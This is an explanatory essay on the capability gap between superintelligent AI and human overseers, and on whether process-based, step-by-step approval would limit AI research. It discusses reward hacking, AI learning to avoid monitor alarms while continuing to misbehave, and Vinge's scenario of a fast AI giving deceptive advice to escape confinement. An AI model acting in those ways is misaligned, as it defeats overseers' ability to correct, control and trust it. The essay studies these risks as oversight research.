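# How far AI could exceed human ability, and whether human supervision of each step would limit its research

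## What the question is: the gap, the overseer and the step

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In an early definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but Bostrom argued that they don't qualify because they are not intellects. They also do much worse than one brain at many tasks; for example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

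A definition of this kind sets a threshold but doesn't specify how far past it an AI might go, or in what respect. Those questions matter most to the overseer, which is the person, team or trusted AI that judges another AI's work. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the AI and its overseer. Writers often illustrate the gap with comparisons to animals or chess engines, but it could consist of several quite different advantages.

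### Speed, number and quality

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster than they are at other work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these to the ways a baker can get better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

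Computers make the first two forms easy to imagine. Bostrom put the speed of computer components at ten million times that of neurons, and anyone with the hardware can copy a program as often as they like. There is no such figure for quality. In the guide's words, it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor". Bostrom thought that each form could eventually produce the others, since a very fast team of ordinary researchers might in time design a better mind.

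An AI could exceed people in speed, in the number of copies working at once, or in the quality of its reasoning, and these advantages pose very different problems for an overseer. Suppose an AI writes reports on which chemical compounds deserve testing as drugs. If its only advantage is speed, the overseer can make it wait while people read. If ten thousand copies work at once, the overseer can read two hundred reports picked at random and learn roughly how good the rest are. But if a single copy working at an ordinary pace recommends a compound because of an argument the overseer can't follow, neither remedy solves the problem, since waiting only gives the overseer more time with the same argument and a larger sample only adds more arguments like it.

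Both remedies have drawbacks, even where they work. Waiting loses some of the benefit of a fast system, and Sandberg (2018) warned that faster computation strains human control by opening gaps in speed between systems and their overseers. Sampling finds common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If only one of the ten thousand reports contains a disastrous fault, a sample of two hundred has a 2% chance of including it. An overseer with enough time and staff can reduce both problems. Reasoning that the overseer can't follow is a harder problem, because more staff help only if they make the work legible, meaning that the overseer can understand it from what the AI presents without redoing it. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes its subject as supervising systems that may outperform people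 at most of the skills a task needs. Scalable oversight methods usually give the overseer an AI assistant.

### How reward turns into behaviour

An overseer's verdict can permit or block what an AI is about to do. It can also train the AI, through reinforcement learning, to make similar proposals more or less often.

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times and receives a score, called the reward. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to make choices that led to high scores more likely. Nobody has to show the program how to do the task. After enough rounds, it does whatever has tended to earn reward, which may include methods nobody on the project had thought of.

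Long tasks consist of steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, count a step as ending when the AI receives a reward, or a response from its surroundings on which it could act. An experiment that returns data ends a step. An hour of private thinking does not. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest total over all the steps to come,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

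where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ for the next one, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Say that move A earns 1 point at once and leads nowhere, while move B earns nothing now and 10 points a step later. With γ at 0.9, B is worth 9 points and training favours it. With γ at zero only the immediate reward counts, and training favours A. Credit from a late success therefore flows back to the early moves that prepared it, whether or not anyone understands why they helped.

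AI companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in a review of 2025, excerpted in Willison (2025), that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards, such as those for maths and coding puzzles, had become a major new stage of training that year, and that models developed problem-solving strategies during it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits large amounts of reinforcement learning with the dramatic gains of OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 in reasoning and in longer work such as software engineering. Much of this training is outcome-based, which means it rewards the final result however the AI reached it.

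The method's weakness is that it trains the AI to raise a score, which may not capture what the designers intended. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what they intended. It can take a single step, as when chatbots trained on people's ratings tend to tell users what they want to hear because raters like it. Farquhar and colleagues worry more about reward hacking that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an AI might design a sensor for cars and also draft the plan for testing it. Early on, it writes a plan that covers only dry daylight. Months later, it delivers a cheap sensor that is useless in rain but passes the test. The plan looked like a reasonable first version and the test result is genuine, so a reviewer who sees either one separately may find nothing wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the weak plan credit for the pass.

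### Before, after and inside

Overseers can examine a proposed step before the AI takes it, the result afterwards, and the AI's internal workings. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought described the first as supervising process and the second as supervising outcomes. People already trust much work on the basis of its process alone. In Ought's example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, though they had not seen many similar telescopes succeed.

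Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), imagines a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that lets a car measure distances. The AI thinks for a while with no live access to the internet or to people. Then it prints a proposal to list the technical approaches to lidar and the cost of the parts for each. It thinks again and prints a narrower proposal, to search every paper and patent on the subject and group them by approach. Occasionally, the overseer pauses the project after a proposal and judges how reasonable it looks, perhaps compared with some alternatives, before anyone carries it out. That judgment is the AI's only training signal, and it adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal.

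Suppose that a few months later the AI proposes ordering forty prototypes built around an unfamiliar, cheaper laser. The overseer has to decide whether this is a good use of the next month before there is anything to test. That means predicting whether the laser will have enough range, whether the money would do more good on another approach, and whether the order could do any harm. In MONA, the method the DeepMind paper is named after, training counts only the immediate reward from moves A and B, and the overseer adds points to B for the later success they expect from it. If the overseer does not foresee the ten points, and the AI cannot explain where they would come from, A scores higher.

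An overseer of results would leave the AI alone until it delivered a sensor, then measure what the sensor costs to make, its range, and whether it still works in rain or after five years of vibration. Nobody would need to understand the design. But the tests would have to cover everything that matters, including things nobody thought to list, such as harm to pedestrians' eyes. The overseer would also learn late, or never, what the AI did along the way.

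The size of that burden depends on the field. It can be almost zero in mathematics, where a program can verify a computer-checked proof line by line. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote the first complete proof of this kind for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Decades-long forecasts and government policy are at the other extreme because, as Ought pointed out, gathering outcomes ranges from expensive to impossible. As Carlsmith (2025) observed in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, most real evaluation looks at both the product and how it was produced.

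An overseer can supervise an AI's steps without following its thinking. Byrnes examines a version from the writer Holden Karnofsky in which an AI may brainstorm for five hours in a way no human can read, then propose to send one email, which the overseer judges. Ought wanted a stricter version, with little opaque computation between understandable pieces of work. Designers also choose how large a step is. Farquhar and colleagues advise them to make it the largest unit they can evaluate accurately, so a better overseer can allow longer steps.

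The third place an overseer can look is inside the AI. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text, which researchers call the chain of thought. There is some reason to expect it to be informative, because training in effect searches for the reasoning most useful for reaching a rewarded answer, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that this kind of monitoring is effective at detecting misbehaviour today, but cautions that changes in training or further scaling could undermine it. Using a monitor's alarms as a training signal is also risky, because the AI may learn to avoid the alarms while continuing to misbehave. Researchers also try to read the network's internal numbers directly, which is called interpretability. If they could do that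 reliably, an overseer might learn why the AI favoured the unfamiliar laser even when its written case for it was poor.

### Two questions, and why the second concerns safety

The first question is how far AI could exceed its human overseers, and how much of that gap would be in speed, number or quality. The second is whether step-by-step approval, which rewards or permits each proposed step by how good it looks in advance, would mean forgoing research at the frontier. The answers depend on each other. If AI outdoes people mostly in speed and number, approval takes time and staff, but if it outdoes them in quality, approval may prevent the discoveries themselves, since these would begin with steps that look poor to everyone who could approve them.

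The question bears on safety because a method of supervision protects nobody once developers stop using it. Byrnes imagines a contest between two teams. The head of Team A insists that steps be approved, the head of Team B lets the team do whatever produces the most powerful AI, and the question is how much more powerful Team B's AI turns out to be. Many writers call the research ability that Team A gives up the alignment tax. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a worst case in which the only choice is between an unsafe system and no benefit from AI at all, and says reality will probably be less extreme. It also reports two remedies from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano: companies and governments can be willing to accept this loss, or researchers can reduce it until developers will accept it.

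A safer system can fall behind on performance, cost or date, a distinction Kokotajlo (2020) draws in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. Slow approval mainly makes a system more expensive and later to arrive, which a rich or patient developer might accept. Worse performance is harder to make up for with money. Ought expected strong pressure to train systems on results, because doing so can almost always improve their performance on any single measure. Even MONA's inventors do not recommend it for today's systems, whose dangers they consider limited.

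Something close to this has already happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, which used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check lets safe actions through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes, though keener users may have been the first to switch.

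Human approval was also doing little good. Users approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic then paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session that included one request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked it 89% of the time. The testers also became less attentive, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. They had less to lose than real users because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. But the difference between the testers and the automated check is large enough that neither point is likely to fully explain it.

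Anthropic replaced the human who checked each step with an AI overseer that has a narrower job. It checks only whether a command is dangerous. The overseer of the lidar project also has to judge whether a step is a promising way forward. People seem more ready to make that kind of judgement. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of single commands.

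## The view that the gap is one of kind: chimpanzees, ants, chess engines and people from the past

The overseer of the lidar project could sensibly approve the unfamiliar laser only if someone could explain why it might work. Some writers doubt that anyone could explain a superintelligence's ideas in this way, because they expect it to be roughly as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees or ants. They argue mostly by analogy, and their analogies support three claims that are easy to confuse. Dominance means that the more capable side gets its way when the two sides want different things. Unpredictability means that the less capable side can't tell in advance what the other will do. Incomprehensibility means that the less capable side can't grasp why a plan would work, even after a patient explanation.

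Only incomprehensibility directly implies that supervision of each step must fail. Overseers need to judge the steps the AI proposes, with whatever explanation it can give, but they don't need to think of those steps themselves. A chess player who loses to an engine did not foresee its moves, but can recognise the checkmate and review the game to see how it came about. A chimpanzee watching engineers plan a dam can't follow the plan at all, so its approval would be worthless. Dominance and unpredictability can also make supervision fail, but only under a further assumption, such as that the AI is trying to mislead the people who approve its steps.

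### Room above the human range

The analogies depend on the premise that an AI could get far enough ahead of people for comparisons with animals to apply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for this premise in 2008 with two drawings. The first is a line with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, which is how the range of intelligence looks in everyday life. The second puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky defends the second drawing by comparing brains. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, including a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences. A chimpanzee's brain differs much more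 from either of theirs, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky's own candidates for that end of the line, such as a brain the size of Jupiter, came from science fiction, and he admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. He also argued, without relying on fiction, that human brains do research badly because they evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat. If an important insight takes five minutes, a scientist who is awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, but nobody has nearly that many.

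The second drawing shows how much brain designs differ, which may be a poor guide to how much abilities differ. Bostrom attributes the great leap in ability from our ape ancestors to "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization". If minor changes can do that much, the similarity of two human brains doesn't show that their owners have similar abilities. Bostrom's point also suggests that AI developers might pass the human level quickly, without needing a wholly new design. He compares AI progress to a train that is likely to rush through "Humanville Station" without stopping. In support, he quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work.

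### Gorillas, guns and chess engines

Bostrom's best-known comparison is with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. When the book came out, the Oxford Martin School (2014), Bostrom's own institution, applied the comparison to many animal species. The inference is that our fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. This claim is only about dominance, and it would hold even if gorillas understood logging perfectly, because they would still lose their forest.

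In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity with technology that people didn't know was possible. They compare this to the Aztecs facing guns, a comparison Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* In this example, one side dominates the other with a weapon the other had no way to foresee. But the Aztecs didn't need different brains to understand guns, since anyone who saw a few shots fired could work out what a gun was for.

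Greater intelligence doesn't always lead to dominance. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online post, objects that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a sample of one. Chimpanzees also live alongside leopards without ruling over them. A possible reply is that dominance depends on a particular ability that humans have and chimpanzees mostly lack. Bostrom's account suggests that this could be the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. An AI would have this ability too, since it can start with what people have written down.

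Chess engines are the standard example of unpredictability. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the case of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could play at least as well by making those moves themselves. But it is easy to predict that a strong engine will win, as Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book. The rules of chess are public and determine the result of every sequence of moves, but no player can see all their consequences. The engine Stockfish can calculate more of them than people can, so when it makes an odd-looking move, a sensible observer concludes that they missed something in the position and raises their estimate of Stockfish's chances. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that as AIs get better at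 acting in the real world, people will find their actions harder to predict and their success easier to predict.

Neither half of that inference implies that people couldn't follow the moves once they saw them. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, experts can make sense of most moves by AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. They can explain why a move is a leading candidate by listing its advantages and drawbacks, though they may not be able to say why it is better than the runner-up. Moves that baffle them are rare, and many of these become clear after they play out a few variations.

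An overseer with this much understanding could stop AlphaZero from making blunders. But the overseer couldn't reliably pick the best of several good moves, and small differences between good moves add up over a long game. So requiring the overseer's approval would probably make AlphaZero weaker, even though its moves are mostly comprehensible. How much weaker would depend on how often the overseer insisted on another move.

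Weaker players can even judge some positions better than the engine. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on LessWrong, describes one in which White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything. Black can draw under the fifty-move rule by moving the king back and forth. People see this quickly, but Stockfish rates the position as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the draw. Arbital adds that a program less competent than people overall can still be unpredictable to them, because it searches among options they tend to overlook.

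Critics also doubt that the engine's dominance carries over to the real world. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls chess a poor model and argues that wars and elections may be too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly, however clever they are. The two sides in chess also start with equal forces. The forum post puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points, so a large enough head start in material could cancel its advantage. People will have a head start over any AI because they control its hardware and most of the world's resources.

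Arbital draws nearly the opposite lesson from complexity. In tic-tac-toe, a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game is too simple for surprises. More complex settings leave more room for strategies that nobody has considered. These views are compatible. It may be impossible to control an election completely, but there may still be ways to influence one that no campaign has thought of.

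### People from an earlier century

*Strong uncontainability*, a page on LessWrong, imagines asking someone from the tenth century how a person from the twentieth might cool a house. They could suggest reasonable ideas, such as building the house somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they wouldn't think of an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, they wouldn't expect it to work, because they don't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. The page infers that an AI could use facts unknown to us to form plans that we would consider useless even when we saw them in full. Yudkowsky uses the same example in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that attempts to control a superintelligence will fail.

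This is a bigger problem for step-by-step approval than chess is. An honest and careful tenth-century overseer would give the blueprint a low score and the stream a higher one. But the page's definition covers only plans that people wouldn't recognise as good "without being told further background facts". It leaves open what would happen if the inventor taught them those facts.

The inventor could start by asking permission to compress some air in a cylinder, so the overseer could feel it get warmer, and then to let it cool and release it, so the overseer could feel it get colder. An overseer might approve these simple experiments out of curiosity, and the results would be a reason to approve the next one. Electricity would take much longer to teach. All the lessons together might take years, and the inventor couldn't cool the house until they were finished. But people did learn all of this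 within a thousand years, with the same kind of brain. The air conditioner is therefore an extreme example of something unpredictable, but an overseer could understand it unless they had no time for the lessons or didn't trust the inventor.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator, as Quirk mentions. The smith could understand each instruction, such as how to bend a pipe or seal a joint, without having any idea what the finished object would do. An overseer who wants only to rule out obvious harm might be satisfied with understanding each step in this way, but one who has to decide whether the work is worth doing needs to know what it is for.

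How often an overseer would face a blueprint like this depends on how much basic knowledge people still lack. *Strong uncontainability* argues from history that they lack a lot. People in the tenth century didn't know important laws of nature, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know them all. The page also gives arguments on the other side. Some fields seem well understood, so we can be confident that even an arbitrarily clever agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The apparent absence of aliens is also weak evidence that physics doesn't allow faster-than-light travel, which would make their absence harder to explain. These arguments suggest that surprises are less likely in basic chemistry than in human psychology, which the page describes as complicated and full of unknowns.

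### Dogs, chimpanzees and ants

People from different centuries can learn from each other, so an argument that one mind could be incomprehensible to another has to compare different species. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He used the example to argue that weak superhumanity, a faster mind of the same kind, differs profoundly from strong superhumanity, which would require a better kind of mind. This conflicts with Bostrom's suggestion that improvements in the speed, number or quality of minds could each eventually produce the others. Vinge allowed that the result might be different if someone rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

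If human overseers were in the dog's position, no amount of time would be enough for them to understand a proposal. But the example doesn't show that they are. Unlike dogs, people write things down, run experiments and teach mathematics to their children, and they have used all of these to understand things that nobody could have worked out in one lifetime.

Vinge thought that even a mind that was only faster than ours would be hard to confine. He imagined a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner lasts about half a minute for them. Over some years the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. In this argument the faster mind gains dominance through deception, because its masters might fully understand the advice itself and still miss its other effect.

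*Strong uncontainability* distinguishes the tenth-century observer from a chimpanzee that encounters an air conditioner. Nobody can explain the machine to the chimpanzee, even afterwards. The page lists as an open question whether people would be in the chimpanzee's position with a superintelligence. Yudkowsky is more confident in MIRI's list, where he writes that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use and would be unlikely to translate into anything we could understand. He gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example. Later models can write long explanations in ordinary language. These are often useful but may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

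The most detailed case comes from the computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025). Conitzer supposes that ants can somehow make humans serve them, and writes short fictional memoirs by humans serving under different rules. In several, a disease spreads through the colonies, and the rules determine how much the humans can help.

In the first memoir, the humans stick to jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never develop a theory of infectious disease, so they have no idea what to do about it. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters and are free to pursue that satisfaction however they like. They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them, and some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants first. This is reward hacking, which the ants could not have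 anticipated and would not understand if someone told them about it.

Other memoirs describe more careful arrangements. In one, humans may study freely but must do only their usual jobs, so they identify a fungus as the cause and do nothing about it. In another, humans may only give information. They can tell the ants where there is food but can't explain infection to them. In the fifth memoir, which is closest to step-by-step approval, humans may act on their theories as long as the ants can recognise each action. They lead infected ants away from the colony, which helps a little. But an antifungal treatment is too far beyond the ants' understanding to be allowed, and many colonies collapse.

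The humans in the fifth memoir do get some use out of their science. The ants don't know why someone is leading one of them away, but they can recognise the action. This resembles Karnofsky's version of supervision, in which the AI can think in any way and the overseer judges only what it proposes to do. An AI supervised like this could still have ideas that people can't follow, but it could use them only in ways that people could recognise as sensible.

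Conitzer also tries giving the humans more freedom. In one memoir they may change anything except the ant hill and the ants' surroundings, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety. In another, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, but its members disagree about how. The ants lose fewer opportunities under these rules, but the humans now make the important decisions. Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory arrangement.

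Conitzer's story about ants strongly supports conclusions about what would follow if people couldn't understand AI, but it gives little reason to think they couldn't. Ants can't learn what an infection is, however long anyone spends teaching them, and Conitzer builds this into the story. The dispute is over whether there is anything that people, likewise, could never be taught.

### What the view implies for research

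People who hold this view conclude that an overseer who must understand each step would confine the AI to ideas within human reach. Vinge made a version of this argument in 1993. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman AI safe would leave it clearly less able than AIs without them, which is a large alignment tax in the terms used for the contest between Byrnes's two teams. He expected competition to then favour the more dangerous kind of AI.

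Yudkowsky argues in more detail in MIRI's list that an AI that is better than people in some field considers options they don't, so they can't check all of the possibilities. Its outputs take effect in a world that nobody fully understands, so people can't tell by inspecting them whether the consequences will be good. If a plan achieves something people can't already do, that is because the AI has worked out something they don't know. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI whose actions you can fully understand in advance is "much weaker than humans in that domain". He doesn't think any output that people could check would be powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AIs.

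This argument sets a higher standard than step-by-step approval needs. Yudkowsky asks whether people could foresee all the effects of a plan well enough to guarantee that it is safe, and observes that they couldn't do this even if the plan came from a human of equal intelligence who was trying to fool them. A funding committee decides whether an experiment's likely benefits justify its cost and risk without foreseeing all its effects, and it often learns from the result. An overseer could approve a great deal of research on this basis. The argument is stronger for actions that could do enormous or irreversible harm, where a reasonable forecast may not be enough.

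The type of gap also affects whether requiring approval would delay the AI's research or block some of it. If the overseer is like the person from the tenth century, the AI has to spend time on explanations and on experiments meant mainly to convince them. It eventually gets permission to build the air conditioner, perhaps after a less careful rival has already built one. If the overseer is like the ants, no amount of preparation will enable them to judge the antifungal, so they must either give up the discovery or approve it without being able to judge it.

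### Whether analogies can prove anything

An obvious objection is that none of this is evidence about AI, since humans did not build gorillas and chess has fixed rules. Yudkowsky and Soares give part of their answer in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of their supplement. Over thirty years, humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. They argue that something about human brains explains this, even if nobody can define it precisely, just as a forest fire burns people who don't know any chemistry. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks large differences in ability are imaginary, but it gives no indication of how large a difference AI will produce or whether people could follow an AI's explanations.

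Conitzer defends the use of analogy more directly. The worry is about options that humans could never have thought of, so a human author can't give an example and can only illustrate the problem by describing a weaker creature whose limits we can see from outside. Conitzer accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since ants and humans both evolved while we make AI, but says that this doesn't matter for a story about what alignment would look like if someone achieved it. Vinge likewise had "only analogies to point to" for describing the period just after superintelligence arrives.

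People can't give direct examples of ideas they could never understand. This justifies explaining the claim with analogies, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. The claim is also hard to test, because an idea that people could never understand would be difficult to distinguish from one that is wrong or badly explained. An overseer might get some indirect evidence if the AI's unexplained proposals kept succeeding, but would have to permit some of them to find out.

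Conitzer considers the possibility that there is "not much further to go". On this view, an AI might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study, perhaps with AI help. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, though with a lot of effort. Conitzer doubts that human intelligence is near a natural maximum, because humans appeared so recently. Conitzer finds it more plausible that language, culture and AI assistance could keep extending human understanding. But this requires that nothing important lies permanently beyond what people can learn, and Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that.

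Conitzer's evidence is quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively a century after its development. But physicists can calculate with the theory, test its predictions, use it to design electronics and teach students to do the same. An overseer who understood an AI's idea only this well could still check many of the steps that depended on it. Ants can't do anything similar with the theory of infection, so quantum physics seems closer to the air conditioner than to the antifungal.

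## The view that the gap is one of degree, or has no single scale

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality could be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The physicist David Deutsch thinks this is impossible. If Deutsch is right, human overseers could in principle understand any step an AI proposes, and AI would exceed humans only in speed, memory and breadth. Other critics argue that intelligence isn't something an AI could simply have much more of, or that research depends less on intelligence than on experiments. These arguments have different consequences for step-by-step approval.

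### Whether anything is closed to a human mind

Deutsch starts from the theory of computation. A computer is universal if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Even a person with a pencil, enough paper and a list of simple rules can do this, though very slowly. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that because all thinking is a form of computation, "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. Deutsch uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a program that can create new explanations as people do.

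Rees could reply that some ideas might need special brain circuitry that people lack. In an interview with the podcaster Patel, published as *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answers that such a circuit could only be a computer. It would exchange signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and give a person fitted with it the missing ability. Deutsch also thinks that people can use any computer faster than a brain to speed up their own thinking. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes his argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* that believing in things only superhumans could explain is much like believing in the supernatural.

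The theory of computation can't settle the matter alone, because it doesn't explain what people have that chimpanzees lack. Deutsch told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect, despite its smaller memory. If so, apes and people differ mainly in what Deutsch calls software, the knowledge and ways of thinking that a brain runs. Deutsch believes that human software lets people eventually explain anything explicable. This may be true, but it is a conjecture about minds that doesn't follow from brains being universal computers.

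Patel objected that people differ a great deal in what they seem able to understand. In a national literacy survey, over a fifth of Americans couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch thinks these people could learn quantum computing if they wanted to, though they might first have to absorb much of an unfamiliar culture. Patel pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate strongly, at about 0.8, which suggests that biology matters. Deutsch replied that adoptive parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait that the twins share. This is possible, but it is hard to give much weight to a trait that nobody has identified. The dispute also has limited bearing on oversight, because someone who needs twenty years of education to judge an experiment can't judge it this week, whatever the reason.

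*Are Human Brains Universal?*, a post on LessWrong, defends a more modest claim by comparing AI with human civilisation as a whole. Chimpanzees will never launch a rocket, however long they have, but there don't seem to be similarly useful things that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation never could. The post accepts that an AI could be an expert in every field, follow many lines of thought at once, and work with ideas too large for human memory. Such an AI might solve problems in a reasonable time that would take people centuries.

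For an overseer, a delay of centuries has much the same effect as an idea that people can never understand. Suppose an AI's case for an experiment is a proof that would take one person ten working lifetimes to read. Four hundred people could read it in a year, and if each checked their own part, they could be fairly confident that the whole proof was correct. But none of them would understand why it worked, and they would need to understand that to judge what the AI should do next. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Deutsch makes a similar point about young children, who could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic and so carry out any computation. They would have no idea why they were doing it, and if they forgot a rule, they couldn't work it out again.

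*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day paper, parodies arguments of this type by "proving" that no machine can ever be larger than a person. One proof is that people have universal largeness, because they can stand on chairs, put on thick sweaters or climb on each other's shoulders, and no law of physics sets an upper limit. Another is that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together. The parody is unfair to Deutsch in one respect, since better tools do extend what people can understand. But it correctly distinguishes the abilities people could gain from those they have when they meet the machine. Technology that speeds up human thought will help overseers only if it arrives in time. Until then, they can ask an AI assistant to explain the work, but they must decide how far to trust the assistant.

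Although Deutsch thinks people could understand an AGI's ideas, he wouldn't want them to approve each one. He argues that a stream of external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to a thinking program, as it is to human creativity, and that developers will have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective. Reinforcement learning has since produced systems that do advanced mathematics, so this kind of training can produce impressive intellectual work. Deutsch could reply that proving a given theorem resembles winning at chess, because someone else has set the goal. His worry would then apply mainly to deciding which questions are worth asking, a decision that step-by-step approval would directly affect.

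### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The technology writer Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, doubts that superhuman AI is likely, but rejects the argument from universal computation. All computers are equivalent if they have unlimited time and memory, but no real computer has either. Kelly expects different hardware to be good at different kinds of thinking, as different animals are. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly thinks people wrongly imagine intelligence as something like loudness, which could keep rising past the human level. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept and expects AIs to be "extra-human", meaning different from us but not above us.

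Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, explain why a single scale is a problem. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each should count. Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 both at designing experiments and at noticing problems in the laboratory, while an AI scores 95 at the first and 20 at the second. If the two abilities count equally, the person has the higher average, 60 to 57.5. If design counts twice as much, the AI is ahead by 70 to 60, and on Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view neither result is the correct one.

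But if the AI's lower score rises to 65, it is ahead under any weighting of the two abilities. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be ahead in this way in practically every field, so the idea doesn't require a single scale. Garfinkel and colleagues parody the assumption that one is needed. They pretend to reject "human-level largeness" because nobody has specified whether it means height, volume or weight. They then pretend to conclude that machines will always be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, but a cargo ship is larger on all three.

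Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over AI for as long as its architecture differs from ours. Kelly argues on engineering grounds that a machine that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialised one. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2017, because a single language model can write programs, translate and prove theorems, and can run specialised software, such as a chess engine, when needed.

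An AI also doesn't have to be better than people at everything to beat them at a particular task. Stockfish misjudges some chess positions that people read easily, such as a drawn position where White's extra pieces are useless. But *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* mentions that in November 2020 another engine, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura despite starting two pawns down. People's better judgement of a few unusual positions is little help if they can't steer the game towards them.

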